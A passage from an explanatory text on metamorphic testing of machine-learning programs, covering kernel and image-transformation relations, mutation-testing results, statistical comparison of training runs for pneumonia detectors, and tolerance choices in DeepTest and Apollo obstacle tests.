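The pixel values enter these formulas only through the kernel K. If a change to the images leaves K the same for every pair of images, training solves the same problem and every score stays the same. To prove a relation, it is enough to examine K.

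The main relation reorders the 64 pixels in the same way in every training and test image. Dwarakanath and colleagues used two kernels. The linear kernel multiplies matching pixels and adds the products. For the three-pixel images (1, 2, 3) and (4, 0, 5), it gives 4 + 0 + 15 = 19. Moving the first pixel of each image to the end produces (2, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 4), and the kernel gives 0 + 15 + 4 = 19. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is e^(−γ·d²), where γ is a constant and d² is the sum of the squared differences between matching pixels. For these images, d² is 9 + 4 + 4 = 17 before the change and 4 + 4 + 9 = 17 after it. Reordering the terms never changes a sum, so the relation holds for images of any size.

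Similar arguments justify three other relations. Adding the same constant to every pixel leaves the RBF kernel unchanged because the constant cancels in each difference. Shuffling the training examples only reorders the terms and constraints of the minimisation. The third relation applies to the linear kernel and needs no retraining. For a test image x, the score must change by the same amount from x to 2x as from 2x to 3x, because both changes equal Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ). Since these relations are exact, the tester can treat any difference greater than 0.000001 as a violation.

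To measure how well the relations detect faults, Dwarakanath and colleagues used a tool that makes small changes to Python code. It produced 52 mutants of the linear version and 50 of the RBF version. After discarding those that crashed or didn't affect the output, they were left with the same six for both kernels. In all six, the program read each image's label from the wrong column of the data file, so it used a pixel value as the label.

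Reordering the pixels exposed all six mutants because it put a different pixel in that column, which changed the supposed labels. Adding a constant to every pixel also exposed all six in the RBF version. Shuffling the training examples exposed none, presumably because each image kept the same wrong label.

### Reordering colours and turning images

The other classifier was a 32-layer ResNet, or residual network. Dwarakanath and colleagues used the official version in TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks, to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

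A tester can't reorder the pixels of these photographs arbitrarily, because a ResNet consists mostly of convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the image and combine neighbouring pixels at each position. Scrambling them would separate neighbouring pixels, and the network would learn badly even if its code were correct. Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore looked for changes that keep neighbouring pixels together.

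The colour relation reorders the red, green and blue values of every pixel, in all the training and test images. There are six possible orders, including the original. At a given pixel, the first layer calculates

r·w_r + g·w_g + b·w_b,

where r, g and b are the colour values and the w's are the weights for them. If the images now list blue first, a network whose weights are also in the new order calculates the same sum. Its later layers then receive the same numbers as before, and its final answer is the same.

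The orientation relation rotates or transposes every training and test image. Transposing an image swaps its rows and columns. The eight possible versions, including the original, are the four rotations and the transpose of each. Dwarakanath and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 image with rows (1, 2, 3), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1), and a 2 × 2 grid of weights with rows (1, 0) and (2, 3). Sliding the grid over the image gives an output with rows (6, 10) and (5, 4). Transposing both the image and the grid gives an output with rows (6, 5) and (10, 4), the transpose of the first. The same happens in each layer, so the network can still produce the same classification.

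The tester rotates the training images as well as the test image, so the network learns to label a rotated 6 as a 6, even though it looks like a 9. The relation therefore doesn't depend on what a person would see in the picture. Rotating only the test image would cause trouble for digits like this.

These arguments prove less than the ones for the support vector machine. They show that rearranging the old weights gives good weights for the changed images, but not that training, which starts from random weights, will find them. Changing the images while keeping the same starting weights is equivalent to keeping the images and rearranging the starting weights. The tester is in effect comparing runs with different starting weights, which usually produce different networks. Dwarakanath and colleagues rely on earlier research which found that these networks have a similar loss, even though their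 weights differ.

The equivalence also requires every other training step to treat the changed images in the corresponding way. Many training programs add left-to-right mirror images to their data. Mirroring an image after a quarter turn has the same effect as flipping the original upside down, so the network trains on variations it would not otherwise have been given. The orientation relation could then fail even if the code is correct.

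Dwarakanath and colleagues checked both relations on unmutated programs. They trained one network for each version of the images and recorded the loss on the test images at regular intervals. They calculated the standard deviation of the loss across the versions at each point, then took the highest value during training. The table shows this maximum for each network and set of images.

| Network | Images | Spread when colours are reordered | Spread when images are turned |
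|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| ResNet | House numbers (SVHN) | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| ResNet | Fruit | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNet | Digits | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| VGGNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NIN | CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Dwarakanath and colleagues considered all these values small, but the highest spread is 48 times the lowest, and it belongs to the combination they later used in their main experiment.

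### Normalising and scaling the test images

The other two relations are exact because of a step at the start of this particular program. Before classifying an image, the program normalises it, which means that it subtracts the average μ of all the values in the image and divides by their standard deviation σ:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ.

The normalised image x′ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the tester normalises a test image before submitting it, the program's own normalisation calculates (x′ − 0) / 1, which is x′. The category and the loss should therefore be the same as for the original image.

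The scaling relation multiplies every value in the test image by a positive constant k. The average becomes kμ and the standard deviation kσ, so the program calculates

(kx − kμ) / (kσ) = (x − μ) / σ.

For example, the values 10, 20 and 30 have an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 8.16, and normalising them gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling them to 20, 40 and 60 doubles both the average and the standard deviation, so normalising gives the same values.

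Dwarakanath and colleagues treated any difference of at least 0.1 in the output as a violation. Both relations work on a network that somebody else has trained, and a tester can check them in seconds. Their scope is narrow because they follow from the normalisation, not from what the network has learned. They would not hold for a program that skips this step or normalises all images with one shared average.

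### Sixteen mutants of the ResNet

Training on all of CIFAR-10 took the researchers about 105 hours on an Intel CPU. A GPU would have been faster, but its results varied from run to run even after they had fixed the random numbers. They suspected Nvidia's software but could not determine the cause. They therefore kept the CPU and used 10% of the images, 5,029 for training and 1,010 for testing, which cut each run to about 10 hours. The study took 392 runs, or 163 days of computing. Checking the colour and orientation relations on a single mutant requires at least thirteen runs, one for each version of the images, which takes more than five days.

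The mutation tool produced 459 mutants of the ResNet program. Dwarakanath and colleagues removed those that crashed, changed code the program never reaches, or altered settings such as the learning rate (the size of the steps in training). Of the 16 that remained, four changed the loss function, three made the program read fewer training files, three changed how the learning rate falls during training, two swapped training and testing, and four changed the network's design, two of them by padding the wrong part of the data.

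For the colour and orientation relations, a mutant counted as caught if the spread of its test loss exceeded 9, and the table gives the spread for those mutants. For normalising and scaling, the table shows only whether the outputs differed. A dash means that the relation did not catch the mutant.

| Mutant | Turn images | Reorder colours | Scale | Normalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c49 | 23.8 | 23.3 | caught | – |
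| c43 | 11.5 | 9.6 | – | – |
| c44 | 9.2 | 27.4 | – | – |
| c29 | 18.1 | – | – | – |
| c31 | 9.1 | – | – | – |
| c32 | 9.1 | – | – | – |
| c221 | – | infinite | – | – |
| c50 | – | – | caught | caught |
| c9, c30, c45, c116 | – | – | – | – |
| r6, r48, r49, r67 | – | – | – | – |

The four relations caught eight of the sixteen mutants, and three of them together caught all eight. Turning the images caught the most, with six. The relations that took little compute were still useful, since normalising and scaling both caught mutant c50, which had passed the tests that took days of training.

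No relation caught any of the four mutants whose names begin with "r", which changed the network's design. Dwarakanath and colleagues report that these changes had no noticeable effect on the outputs. Mutant r48, for example, adds extra padding, which gives the network more weights than intended. But the network is still convolutional, so rearranging its weights compensates for reordered colours just as well, and the program normalises each image in the same way. All four relations therefore hold for the wrong design too. Comparing the number of weights with the intended number would reveal r48 without any training.

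By the same reasoning, it is surprising that the relations caught mutants of the loss function. Mutant c29 subtracts a term that the original program adds to the loss to discourage large weights. The algebra behind the colour and orientation relations still applies, because rearranged weights give the same loss on rearranged images whether the term is added or subtracted. The relations probably caught the mutant because subtracting the term made training unstable, so that runs with different starting points drifted far apart. If so, these two relations mainly detect faults that make training erratic, and could miss a fault that makes the network consistently worse.

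### What the 71% counts

Dwarakanath and colleagues report that their approach caught 71% of the implementation bugs, or 20 out of 28. This combines 12 out of 12 for the support vector machine with 8 out of 16 (50%) for the ResNet. The 12 are the same six mutants under two kernels, and counting each of them once gives 14 out of 22, or 64%. Those six also share one kind of mistake, which reordering the pixels is almost certain to expose.

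The 50% figure also depends on the threshold. Dwarakanath and colleagues report that any threshold from 5 to 9 would have caught the same number of mutants. With a threshold of 10, the tests would have caught only 6 of 16, because mutants c31 and c32 had spreads of 9.1 and no other relation caught them. With a threshold below 4.8, the test would have reported a fault in the correct program. That 4.8 comes from one set of six training runs, and the study doesn't establish how much it would change with different random starting weights.

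Each network would also need its own threshold. An unmutated VGGNet had a spread of 0.1, so a fault could make its training fifty times more variable and still stay well below the threshold of 9. In a later paper, *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, ur Rehman and Izurieta apply statistical tests instead of a fixed threshold.

### A larger set of mutants

Sixteen mutants is a small sample, and so is the set of 24 that Xie and colleagues used for nearest neighbours. Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, repeated the nearest-neighbour experiment with 709 mutants generated by two tools. They tested the same version of Weka with the same eleven relations, and included a mutant only if the tests reached the line of code that it changed.

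The relations killed 105 of the 709 mutants, or 14.8%. Xie and colleagues reported killing 19 of 24, or 79%. A fair comparison excludes three mutants that survived in the earlier study because they changed lines that the tests never reached, which raises the earlier result to 19 of 21, or about 90%. Saha and Kanewala believe that Xie and colleagues used a limited selection of possible code changes, which did not represent potential faults well.

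There is reason to doubt the exact size of the drop. A random sample of mutants should have roughly the same kill rate whatever its size, yet in this study the rate fell as the number of mutants grew. In a separate comparison, with 100 mutants drawn at random from each tool, the relations killed 43.6% and 35.1%, which is hard to reconcile with 14.8% for the full set. Both rates are still far below 79%.

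The number of test inputs may explain part of the gap. Xie and colleagues ran each relation on 300 random inputs, while Saha and Kanewala used ten in at least some of their experiments. Many mutants violate a relation on only a small share of inputs. One mutant in the earlier study violated the relation about deleting a class on 4.67% of inputs. Ten random inputs would reveal that violation about 38% of the time, while 300 would almost certainly reveal it. Saha and Kanewala found that larger training sets made little difference, but they did not report whether more test inputs would have helped.

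The comparison is also a reason for caution about the ResNet result, because Dwarakanath and colleagues used even fewer mutants and removed every change to a training setting. In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning*, Panichella and Liem question more generally how well current mutation testing of deep learning fits the original idea of the technique.

### Testing the framework instead of the classifier

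More recent work avoids some of these difficulties by looking for real faults in deep-learning frameworks, the libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, that supply layers and training routines for building networks. A fault in a framework can affect every program that uses it. Earlier testers had written relations for single framework functions. Mu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing*, observe that some faults appear only when several functions work together, so their tool, ModelMeta, tests whole networks.

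ModelMeta inserts extra layers into an existing network, multiplies their output by zero and adds the result to the original calculation. The extended network should therefore produce the same output as the original. The tool can insert almost any layer in this way, so testers don't need a new relation for each function.

ModelMeta calculates the zero from the network's own intermediate results, because multiplying by the number 0 would exercise very little of the framework. Three of its four structural relations use an inequality and ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In the table, a and b are the outputs of two layers.

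| Relation | How ModelMeta obtains zero | Result for a = 3, b = −5 | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete square | ReLU of −(a + b)² | ReLU(−4) = 0 | 8 |
| Absolute inequality | ReLU of abs(a + b) − abs(a) − abs(b) | ReLU(−6) = 0 | 6 |
| Triangle inequality | ReLU of abs(abs(a) − abs(b)) − abs(a + b) | ReLU(0) = 0 | 9 |
| Inverse number | a + (−a) | 0 | 5 |

In one test, ModelMeta used the complete square in a network built in the MindSpore framework. The product with the extra layers should have been 0, but MindSpore returned −1,048,576. MindSpore's developers traced this to the precision of its multiplication function. A test of that function alone would probably have missed the fault, because only a particular chain of functions triggered it.

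Mu and colleagues applied ModelMeta to PyTorch, MindSpore and ONNX, which developers use to move models between frameworks. They started from 17 networks for tasks such as classifying images and generating text. ModelMeta found 31 new bugs: 14 crashes, 10 inaccurate results, 5 cases of misused memory or graphics processors, and 2 cases of unreasonable slowness. The four structural relations account for 28 of them, and relations for single functions, taken from earlier work, account for the other 3. The frameworks' developers confirmed 27 bugs (10 in PyTorch, 13 in MindSpore and 4 in ONNX) and fixed 11.

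These are real faults in widely used software, so they are better evidence than a percentage of mutants. The relations also rest on arithmetic rather than on the hope that two training runs will end in similar places. Applying them still takes some judgement. Of the 43 cases ModelMeta reported, 12 (28%) were false alarms. The researchers discarded four, and developers rejected eight. Some came from a badly configured computer and others from abnormal values. In standard computer arithmetic, for instance, zero multiplied by infinity gives an undefined value instead of zero, so an extra layer that returns infinity breaks the relation even if the framework is correct. Mu and colleagues also had to set thresholds for how much two outputs, running times or amounts of memory may differ, which they did for each network after preliminary runs.

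The bug counts do not reliably show which of the four relations is best. ModelMeta uses a learning routine to select each relation, so a relation may have found more bugs simply because ModelMeta applied it more often. When Mu and colleagues left relations out, the tool generated less varied networks, but they did not measure the effect on the number of bugs.

ModelMeta also does not test the developer's own code. If a program reads its labels from the wrong column, or gives a layer too many weights as mutant r48 does, the extended network repeats the mistake, so the two outputs agree.

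## Relations for models whose training is random: a pneumonia detector

Correct training runs differ, so a relation that involves retraining can't require equal outputs, and comparing a single pair of runs gives little evidence of whether the program has a bug. Dwarakanath and colleagues fixed the seed, the number that determines a program's random values, and chose a threshold by hand. The alternative is to leave the training random and compare many runs.

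### Comparing two sets of runs

Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, credits this method, statistical metamorphic testing, to Guderlei and Mayer. For a classifier it works as follows.

1. The tester applies the input transformation to all the data, the training images as well as the test images.
2. The tester trains the program *n* times on the source data and *n* times on the follow-up data, with a new seed each time.
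3. The source models score the original version of a test image and the follow-up models score the altered version. This gives two samples of *n* scores.
4. The tester assumes for the sake of argument that both samples come from the same distribution, and calculates how often chance alone would then produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This probability is the p-value.
5. If the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, called the significance level or α, the tester reports a violation.

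The significance level α controls the rate of false alarms. With α = 0.05, a correct program that satisfies the relation will fail about one test in twenty. Lowering α reduces false alarms but causes more faults to be missed.

In this example with made-up numbers, a tester trains a program five times on the original X-rays and five times on mirrored ones, and records the pneumonia score for one patient after each run. To keep the example short, a correct and a faulty version of the program give the same scores when trained on the original X-rays.

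| Training runs | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Source, both programs | 0.81, 0.77, 0.84, 0.79, 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Follow-up, correct program | 0.78, 0.83, 0.76, 0.80, 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Follow-up, faulty program | 0.70, 0.75, 0.66, 0.72, 0.67 | 0.70 |

A tester with only one run of each kind could easily reach the wrong conclusion. The correct program might produce 0.84 and 0.73, which looks like a violation, and the faulty one might produce 0.74 and 0.75, which looks fine.

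With all ten scores, the tester can use a permutation test. If mirroring makes no difference, every division of the ten scores into two groups of five was equally likely. There are 252 such divisions. For the correct program, 186 of them (74%) give averages at least 0.01 apart, so the observed difference could easily be due to chance. For the faulty program, only 4 (1.6%) give averages at least 0.09 apart, so the tester reports a violation. Three runs of each kind would not have been enough, because six scores allow only 20 divisions and even the most extreme result would have a p-value of 10%.

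### Two networks and seven relations

ur Rehman and Izurieta applied the method in 2025 to two convolutional networks that sort chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia". One is an open-source program with 27 layers, and the other, which they built themselves, has 12. Both train on 5,216 X-rays, of which 3,875 show pneumonia, for at most ten passes through the data. A further 440 images help the program decide when to slow or stop the training, and 624 serve as the test set.

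Each of the seven relations changes the training, validation and test images in the same way. The output relation is that the results for a given test image, over many runs, should not differ significantly.

| Relation | Change to every image | Why the results should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Slight blur, with a radius of 1 | A good model should tolerate so small a change |
| Flip | Top and bottom swapped | Pixels keep their relationship to each other |
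| Mirror | Left and right swapped | A network should learn from the relationships between pixels, not their positions |
| Rectangle | Small rectangle near the border, outside the chest | It is the same in every image, so it can't help to tell the classes apart |
| Rotation | Half-turn | A half-turn is a flip followed by a mirror |
| Dots | 300 to 1,000 scattered single-pixel dots | They imitate dust on the X-ray machine or a malfunction |
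| Sharpening | Slight sharpening | It imitates a hospital department enhancing its images |

The flip, the mirror and the rotation resemble the orientation relation for the ResNet, and the same argument about rearranged weights supports them. The other four relations are only expected to hold. Before testing, ur Rehman and Izurieta checked that none of the seven changes significantly affected the accuracy of the unmutated model, but the tests rely on a stronger property. Blurring removes detail, so a correct program trained on blurred X-rays might give a particular patient 0.77 on average instead of 0.79 and still be just as accurate overall. With enough runs, a statistical test will detect this harmless shift and report a violation.

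### Four ways to compare the outputs

ur Rehman and Izurieta trained each program 30 times on the source data and 30 times on the follow-up data, and compared the results for each test image in four ways.

Maximum voting checks whether most of the follow-up models predict the same class as most of the 30 source models. It ignores the size of the majority. If "pneumonia" gets 16 of the 30 votes from the source models and 14 of 30 from the follow-up models, voting finds a violation, though chance easily explains the change. If it gets all 30 votes and then 16, voting finds no violation, though chance would produce such a shift less than once in 10,000 times.

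The chi-square test compares the vote counts themselves. In an example from the paper, 25 of 30 source models and 23 of 30 follow-up models predict pneumonia. The p-value is about 0.5, so this does not count as a violation. The chi-square test is unreliable when a count falls below five, so ur Rehman and Izurieta used Fisher's exact test in those cases.

The t-test compares scores. The tester finds the class that most source models predict, collects the scores for that class from both sets of models, and calculates

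t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(s²ₓ/n + s²ᵧ/n),

where x̄ and ȳ are the average scores and s²ₓ and s²ᵧ their variances. A large t in either direction means a small p-value. Another example from the paper shows the advantage. Six source models give scores between 0.71 and 0.79, and six follow-up models give scores between 0.51 and 0.57. Every model still predicts the same class, so neither voting nor the chi-square test would report a difference, but t is about 13.6, far beyond what chance would produce.

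The t-test assumes that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and some of these scores did not. The fourth method, the permutation test from the worked example, does not need that assumption, and it gave the same kill rate as the t-test for every relation.

### What the relations caught

ur Rehman and Izurieta inserted 103 faults, using a mutation tool and, for code inside libraries that the tool could not reach, by hand. Most of the resulting mutants crashed, were invalid or behaved exactly like the original. That left 14 mutants, seven for each network. One of them omits a step that combines the calculated adjustments to the weights. The table gives the number of mutants, out of seven, that each relation killed.

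| Relation | 27 layers: voting | 27 layers: chi-square or Fisher | 27 layers: t-test | 12 layers: voting | 12 layers: chi-square or Fisher | 12 layers: t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Flip | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mirror | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Rectangle | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Rotation | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Dots | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
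| Sharpening | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All seven together | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All seven relations together killed 12 of the 14 mutants, whichever method the researchers used. Results for single relations depended heavily on the method. Sharpening killed nine mutants in total by the t-test, one by voting and none by the chi-square test. The two networks also gave different results. By voting, rotation was the worst relation on the 27-layer network and tied for the best on the 12-layer one.

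One mutant of each network survived every relation and every method. For these mutants, ur Rehman and Izurieta found that all the trained networks gave the same class and score for every X-ray. Such a program satisfies any relation that requires unchanged results, just as a sine program that always returns 0 satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. An accuracy check would quickly reveal the problem, since 390 of the 624 test images show pneumonia and a network that always gives the same answer is right either 62.5% or 37.5% of the time.

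The same kind of fault had gone undetected four years earlier in *Statistical Metamorphic Testing of Neural Network Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rehman and Izurieta, 2021), which used the same four methods and three simpler relations. These relations reorder the input measurements, add a measurement that is always 0, or add a constant. The tests killed all three mutants of each of two programs that detect network attacks, but only two of the three mutants of a program that predicts cancer types. The surviving mutant again gave the same answer for every case.

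### Ranking the relations

Testing one program with all seven relations takes at least 240 training runs, 30 on the source data and 30 for each relation. To reduce this number, ur Rehman and Izurieta looked for smaller sets of relations that kill the same mutants. They first chose the relation that kills the most mutants, then repeatedly added the one that kills the most of the remaining mutants until no killable mutant was left.

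For the 27-layer network and the chi-square test, the mirror and the rectangle tied at four mutants killed each, but not the same four. An earlier method by Srinivasan and Kanewala would choose between them at random, whereas ur Rehman and Izurieta try both. The tester needs to add only the dots after starting with the mirror, but both the mirror and the dots after starting with the rectangle, so the procedure keeps the mirror and the dots.

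| Comparison | 27-layer network | 12-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Rectangle, then blur | Rotation, then dots |
| Chi-square or Fisher | Mirror, then dots | Rectangle, then rotation |
| t-test or permutation test | Rectangle or dots | Mirror or rectangle |

With the t-test, one relation is enough, which reduces the number of training runs from 240 to 60. But ranking the relations required the full experiment, at least 3,360 training runs for the 14 mutants. The ranking also depends on six killable mutants per network, and only the rectangle relation with the t-test is sufficient alone for both networks. Ur Rehman and Izurieta acknowledge that a reduced set may suit only the first few versions of a program, and suggest updating it from the records of later tests.

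### False alarms with 624 images

A kill counts as evidence only if the correct program would pass the same test, and testing each image separately makes a pass less likely. With 624 test images and α = 0.05, a correct program should show a significant difference on about 31 images by chance. If one such image counts as a violation, the correct program will probably fail. Using seven relations adds to the risk, since seven independent tests on even one image would produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time.

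Before publication, a reviewer asked how the tester should decide when some images differ significantly and others do not (PeerJ, *Review History*, 2024). In the published paper, ur Rehman and Izurieta reply that testing images one at a time shows which X-rays expose a fault, and that testers can reuse those images in later tests. They describe no correction for the number of tests and do not report how often the relations failed on the unmutated networks.

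Some of the kills may therefore be false alarms. The rectangle's success is suspicious because the source and follow-up data are almost the same, differing only in a few pixels changed the same way in every image, and a faulty program should behave almost the same on both. Erratic training, which the paper suggests for the mutant that omits a step, would not explain a kill either. If the 30 source runs and the 30 follow-up runs are equally erratic, their scores still come from the same distribution.

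A tester could measure the problem directly by training another 30 models on the unchanged source data and comparing them with the first 30, since any violation would then be a false alarm. To reduce false alarms, the tester could divide α by the number of images, which gives 0.00008 here, or compare a single figure per run, such as the loss over the whole test set.

Voting has no significance level to adjust. If each model trained by a correct program is equally likely to give either class for a borderline X-ray, two sets of 30 models will have opposite majorities more than a third of the time.

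Yoo's experiment gives some idea of how often false alarms occur in practice. The program was a randomised search that chooses which features a software company should build within its budget, and the relation was that reordering the list of features should not change the quality of the result. Yoo ran each program 30 times on the original list and 30 times on the reordered one. Ten of the 96 mutants behaved exactly like the original program, so any violation from them was a false alarm. Across nine versions of the problem, these ten mutants produced 11 false alarms in 90 tests, or 12%, more than twice the intended 5%.

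A stricter significance level can miss more mutants. On one version of the problem, lowering α from 0.09 to 0.01 reduced the number of killed mutants from 28 to 22. All 22 were programs that never finished, so the statistical comparison killed none of them.

### How many runs

Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, show how to calculate what a test is likely to miss. Let β be the acceptable probability of missing a fault. The smallest difference in averages that the test will catch with probability at least 1 − β is roughly

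δ = (s/√n) · (t₁₋α/₂ − tᵦ),

where s combines the spread of the two samples (s² = s²ₓ + s²ᵧ) and the two t values come from standard tables. Suppose, for illustration, that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the tester accepts α = 0.05 and β = 0.2.

| Runs on each side | Smallest difference the test reliably catches |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.037 |
| 120 | 0.018 |

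Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many runs. Dividing α by 624, the number of images, reduces false alarms but raises the detectable difference for 30 runs from 0.037 to about 0.066, so the corrected test would miss some faults that the uncorrected test would catch. The right balance depends on which error is worse. In 2021 Rehman and Izurieta reported their results at α = 0.1 as well as 0.05, because they considered a missed fault in a security or medical system worse than a false alarm.

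When testing ordinary software, Guderlei and colleagues accepted a one-in-three chance of each kind of error in a single test, then repeated the test 501 times and took the majority verdict. This reduces the probability of a wrong verdict to below 3 in 100,000 for differences of at least δ, but it takes about 250,000 runs of the program. If each run were an hour of training, one machine would need more than 28 years.

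### What fixing the seed gains and hides

A fixed seed makes a training run repeatable, so a tester who finds a violation can reproduce it while looking for the cause. It can also help tests detect many more faults. Guderlei and colleagues tested a program that generates random patterns of lines, part of a library that France Télécom used to model its networks. Their statistical tests killed 66 mutants. When they fixed the seed and compared each mutant's outputs with those of the original program, they killed 139. They suggest that the statistical tests did worse because they reduced each complex pattern to four numbers.

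That comparison needed a correct version of the program that used its random numbers in the same order, and nobody has one for a new pneumonia detector. In a metamorphic test, fixing the seed gives the source and follow-up runs the same starting weights, but the images differ, so training still proceeds differently. Repeating the test gives the same two scores, so the tester can't tell whether the gap between them comes from a fault or from that one seed. Rearranging the starting weights to match the images, as in the argument for the ResNet's orientation relation, could make the two runs comparable for a mirror or a flip, but not for blurring or scattered dots.

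ur Rehman and Izurieta also give practical objections. A large project may use many libraries, each with its own random numbers, and some offer no way to fix them. Some functions in PyTorch stop with an error when the developer asks for repeatable results, and the repeatable mode can slow training.

A fixed seed also hides how much a program varies. Suppose a fault makes one training run in five collapse. A tester who uses one seed has an 80% chance of picking a run that looks normal, but 30 runs with different seeds would include at least one collapse 99.9% of the time. The tester would still have to look at the spread of the scores, because if source and follow-up runs collapse equally often, a comparison of their averages will usually pass.

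## Relations taken from knowledge of the task: driving and object recognition

The relations for the pneumonia detector changed the training images, so every test took dozens of training runs. A tester with a finished network needs relations that change only its input, and these usually come from knowledge of the task. For example, a light shower does not change the direction of the road, so a car should steer the same way with or without the rain.

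Such tests take little effort, but no proof supports them, and the tester has to decide how the second output must compare with the first. It may have to be nearly the same as the first, keep everything in it, or differ from it, and each choice exposes different failures.

### Steering that should stay almost the same

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) tested three networks that steer a car using pictures from its front camera. The networks (Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch) had all finished in the top six of a 2016 competition run by the education company Udacity. Each outputs a steering angle of up to 25 degrees either way, scaled to between −1 and 1.

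The DeepTest tool makes altered copies of photographs from real drives. It can change the brightness or contrast, blur the picture, shift, enlarge, slant or rotate it, or add artificial fog and rain. A mild alteration should not change the steering angle much.

Requiring exactly the same angle would be too strict. A network seldom returns the same number for two different pictures, and small differences are harmless because a car can take a bend safely at slightly different angles. A very loose relation, on the other hand, would miss real failures. Tian, Pei and colleagues settled on

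(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ̂ᵢ is the human label for picture i, meaning the angle that counts as correct, and θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered picture. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures, which is the average of the squared differences between its angles and the labels. The tester chooses λ. The network already differs from the labels on ordinary pictures, so its usual error gives an idea of how large a difference is normal.

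The formula departs from the usual definition of a metamorphic relation because it compares the follow-up output with a label instead of the source output. If a network makes the same large steering error on a clear photograph and on its rainy copy, comparing the two outputs would find nothing, but DeepTest reports a violation. DeepTest therefore needs a label for every source picture.

With λ = 5, Chauffeur's steering angle can differ from the label by up to about 14 degrees and still pass the test. Its mean squared error was 0.06, so the squared difference can reach 0.30, which is a difference of 0.55 on the network's scale. If the label is 7.5 degrees to the right and Chauffeur steers 5 degrees to the left in the rain, the test passes.

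DeepTest also accepts larger differences from less accurate networks. Rambo had an error of 0.05 and Epoch 0.10, so with λ = 5 DeepTest accepts a difference of up to 12.5 degrees for Rambo and almost 18 for Epoch. A difference of 15 degrees would violate the relation for Rambo but not for Epoch.

The table shows how the total number of violations across the three networks depended on λ. "Simple changes" are all the alterations except fog and rain.

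| λ | Largest difference accepted from Chauffeur | Simple changes | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 2 | 9° | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 |
| 5 | 14° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 19° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

Depending on λ, a tester could report 23,391 failures under simple changes or three. The fog result is much less sensitive to λ, but 4,112 of the 4,448 fog violations at λ = 5 came from Rambo alone. Epoch's failures were at least partly caused by a lack of suitable training pictures. Retraining it with foggy and rainy copies reduced its mean squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain.

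The counts for simple changes also depend on a filter. A photograph rotated by 30 degrees may call for different steering, so DeepTest ignores any change that shifts the network's mean squared error over all the pictures by more than a limit ε (0.03 in the table). This removes many invalid tests, but it can also hide serious faults. If a certain increase in brightness made a network fail on most pictures, its mean squared error would rise and the filter would discard that change.

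Tian, Pei and colleagues looked through the 6,339 violations at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, including 820 from a search that combined several alterations in one picture. They judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms, because the network's steering was still safe. The share was 8% for simple changes and under 1% for fog. They checked no other setting, so the number of false alarms among the 23,391 violations at λ = 1 is unknown. The share there was probably larger, since smaller differences also count as violations under the stricter limit.

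A tolerance can also be based on how the output will be used. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) grades each difference in a robot's vision software as minor, small, moderate or large, and counts only the moderate and large ones as violations. It recommends that experts in the application choose the limits, with stricter ones where safety is at stake. Limits chosen this way would not be looser for a less accurate network.

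### Obstacles that should not disappear

Some relations constrain the output in only one direction. Zhou and Sun used one to test Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. They reported faults in it eight days before an Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road in March 2018, according to *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025). Zhou and Sun had no access to Uber's software, so their results do not explain that accident.

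Apollo detects obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Each frame is a cloud of more than 100,000 points in three dimensions. Zhou and Sun tested three steps of the software:

1. A filter uses a detailed map to discard all points outside the region of interest, which consists of the road and its junctions.
2. A convolutional network finds the obstacles among the remaining points.
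3. Another component draws a box around each obstacle.

For the follow-up input, they added a few points at random places outside the region of interest. Such points could be dust, an insect or noise from the sensor. If O is the set of obstacles that Apollo finds in the original frame and O′ the set it finds in the altered one, the relation is

O ⊆ O′,

which means that every obstacle in the first set must also be in the second. An insect 100 metres away should not hide a pedestrian on the road.

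This relation has firmer support than the one for steering in fog, because it also follows from Baidu's description of the filter, which should discard the extra points before the network runs. If an obstacle disappears, some of those points probably influenced a later step.

Zhou and Sun took 1,000 random frames from data that Baidu had recorded on real roads, and ran the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 extra points. For convenience, they checked only whether the number of obstacles fell.

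| Extra points | Frames in which Apollo found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |
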